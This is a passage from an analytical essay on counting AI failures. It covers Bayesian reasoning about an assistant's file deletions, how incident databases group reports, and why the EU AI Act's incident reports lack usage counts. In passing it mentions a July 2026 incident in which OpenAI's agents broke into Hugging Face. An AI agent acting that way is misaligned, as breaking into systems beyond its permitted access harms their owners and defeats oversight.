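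The calculation can consistently start with the 10% share among all products and multiply the odds by 64, or start with the 88% share among products with a reported deletion and multiply by 1. The developer's argument starts with 10% and multiplies by 1, which leaves out the evidence from the deletion. The opposite mistake is to count the deletion twice, by starting with a low opinion of the assistant formed by reading about the deletion and then multiplying by 64. This raises 88% to 99.8%.

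One should condition on the failure having drawn attention only if the prior already describes products that came to attention through failures. A customer who had a view of the assistant before the story broke should start from that view and apply the full likelihood ratio. An analyst who picks products from an incident database should not treat the fact that each has an incident as further evidence against it.

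The analyst can still use any information beyond the fact that at least one failure occurred. Given at least one deletion in 10,000 sessions, the chance that there was only one is 99.5% at the claimed rate and 58% at the sceptic's rate, so learning that there was only one favours the claim by 1.7 to 1. Given at least one in 100,000 sessions, learning this favours the claim by about 2,100 to 1. The last two columns of the first table differ by these factors.

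A related mistake is to include in a count the failure that prompted it. Suppose a company hears of a deletion, begins to monitor the assistant, and sees no deletion in the next 10,000 sessions. Those sessions alone favour the claim by 2.7 to 1. Adding the earlier deletion, without the sessions that preceded it, gives "one deletion in 10,000 sessions" and a ratio of 37 to 1 against the claim. The deletion belongs with the earlier sessions, and if nobody knows how many there were, the company should keep it out of the new count.

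Repeated coverage can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If two newspapers report the same deletion and a reader counts it as two, the likelihood ratio at 10,000 sessions rises from 37 to about 3,700.

### What incident databases collect

The same AI failure can be reported several times. The AI Incident Database, a public collection founded by the engineer Sean McGregor, launched in November 2020. Two years later, it had more than 2,000 reports describing just over 300 incidents, or about seven reports per incident, according to McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Its editors group reports of the same incident, so the number of incidents is a much better count of failures than the number of reports.

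But one incident in the database can cover many failures. McGregor and colleagues define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". They file a later event under the original incident, as a variant, if it has the same causes, produces similar harm and involves the same system. They do this because editors would otherwise have to process every wrong answer from a language model by hand. If a bad release of the coding assistant deleted files for 500 users, all 500 cases could be filed under one incident number. In the formulas, an entry therefore means at least one failure. Grouping has the statistical advantage of not presenting failures with a shared cause as independent.

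The database also lists an incident only after a failure has occurred. It had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but its editors were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian before listing an incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, the "issue", for harm that hasn't yet occurred or been detected. That gives such systems a place in the database, but it doesn't record how often people used them without harm.

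The OECD's AI incident monitor, as Wei and Heim describe it, crawls the web for media reports and classifies them. Its reporting probability is therefore the chance that a failure makes the news, which surely differs between a lost lecture folder and a death. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but in 2022 most of its reports also came from the popular press. Because both draw on the same news coverage, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete. For the same reason, the overlap method would overestimate d.

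Counts from such sources can still support claims about volume. McGregor (2026) mentions in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The count doesn't show that fraud has become more common per deepfake. Santoro points out that nobody can work that out, because there is no registry of synthetic media and no agreed unit of exposure.

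The definitions of incident, issue and variant do not include a count of uses, and neither does the OECD monitor's method of collecting news. Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that is sorting types of incident into phases, from rare to endemic, by estimating the rate of harm and the scale of deployment. A rough estimate of scale may be enough to tell a rare type of harm from an endemic one. It is unlikely to settle a claim that one product has a failure rate of one in a million, because a tenfold difference in N can reverse the conclusion.

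### The European reporting duty

A legal duty to report could raise d for serious failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to report serious incidents to national authorities.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. In July, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not Article 73. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. They include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. The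 duty will therefore probably produce few reports before December 2027.

Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The National Law Review lists reporting for general-purpose models among the requirements that the Omnibus left on their original timetable. However, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

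The form for high-risk systems would be the natural place to collect the denominator, but the European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has no field for the total number of users, sessions or deployments. It has fields for the software version, the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, the likely cause and the "estimated number of users affected", which is part of the numerator. An authority that receives a report of 12 affected users can't tell whether they were 12 of 50 or 12 of 50 million.

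The draft may still change, because the Commission has yet to publish its final guidance on Article 73, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the draft, a provider can close a case as a "non-reportable incident" but must give a reason, which should remove some false reports. The draft also includes the software version, so an authority could separate the failures of a new release from those of older ones, though it couldn't calculate a failure rate for either without usage by version.

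One could defend leaving out usage counts, since an investigator who wants to know how an assistant came to delete a folder needs a detailed account of that case, which a usage count wouldn't improve. But this doesn't justify treating the total number of reports as a measure of safety. Suppose a system has 100 serious failures a year, and its provider notices ten of them and used to report five. If the new duty makes the provider report all ten, the number of reports doubles while the system fails as often as before. The other 90 failures remain unreported because the duty affects only what the provider does with failures it knows about.

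Santoro made the general argument in April 2026, ahead of the EU duty and new reporting rules in several US states. He thinks missing denominators could undermine all of these requirements, and finds that neither the EU, nor the OECD's planned common framework, nor US health regulators have solved the problem. He makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, partly because American regulators require companies to report crashes.

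He adds that even if hospitals knew how often patients came to harm per AI-assisted decision, they would still need to compare that rate with the rate in unassisted care to learn whether the AI was responsible. People also delete files by mistake, so lost files have a similar baseline, but in a single case a log showing which program issued the command is usually enough to tell whether the AI deleted the file.

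### Cost and confidentiality

Most proposals for reporting systems focus on getting more failures reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and reports from the public, because each alone misses cases. It found that voluntary reporting in American health care left out incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and recommend a separate channel for each group of people who may know about an incident. US aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others.

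More reporting channels raise d, so d changes as companies add them. An AI company that opens a channel this year will have more reports next year and will look worse than a competitor that didn't. The competitor may have the same failure rate but hear about fewer of its failures.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 proposal for adverse-event reporting of the kind drug regulators use, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting duties can backfire by discouraging participation or flooding the system with poor data. They would make reporting mandatory only for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest, which limits compliance costs and may build trust. This seems sensible, but it gives severe and mild failures very different reporting probabilities. An analyst would have to count them separately, because no single value of d fits the combined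 count.

A usage count would take little work by comparison. A company that charges for its assistant or limits how much each customer can use it already counts some form of usage, and one total per version each quarter would be enough for every incident in that quarter. Counting eligible trials, such as sessions with write access, takes some extra logging. The breakdown by patient group that Santoro wants for health care would take far more work and requires sensitive data.

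Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Gailmard and colleagues note that developers use trade secrecy to shield information that regulators may need. Wei and Heim add that a system meant for learning works badly if reporters fear fines, and that few systems serve both learning and accountability. McGregor points out that when a company writes an honest account of harm its AI has done, plaintiffs can demand that account in court. He thinks the danger is growing, since a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case in March 2026. The companies best placed to understand AI failures are therefore also the most reluctant to record them. He advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability.

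That arrangement could make products safer while lowering d for everyone outside the company. An outsider who sees one report from a firm that keeps its incident records under legal privilege should assume a small d, which moves the ratio against the claim towards its maximum of 100. Secrecy therefore makes a failure that does become public count more heavily against the developer's claim, at least for a reader who knows the formula.

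These objections apply less to usage counts than to incident records. A statement that the assistant ran 400,000 sessions with write access last quarter describes no harm, and a plaintiff could do little with it alone. Competitors might learn something about sales from it, but the developer could give it to a regulator in confidence or publish a guaranteed minimum. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have established methods for these and would face less political opposition. He notes that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and set up a path to federal reporting. Santoro expects the pressure to come from insurers. Several large ones, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims, and he thinks they will favour companies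 that can demonstrate measurable safety outcomes.
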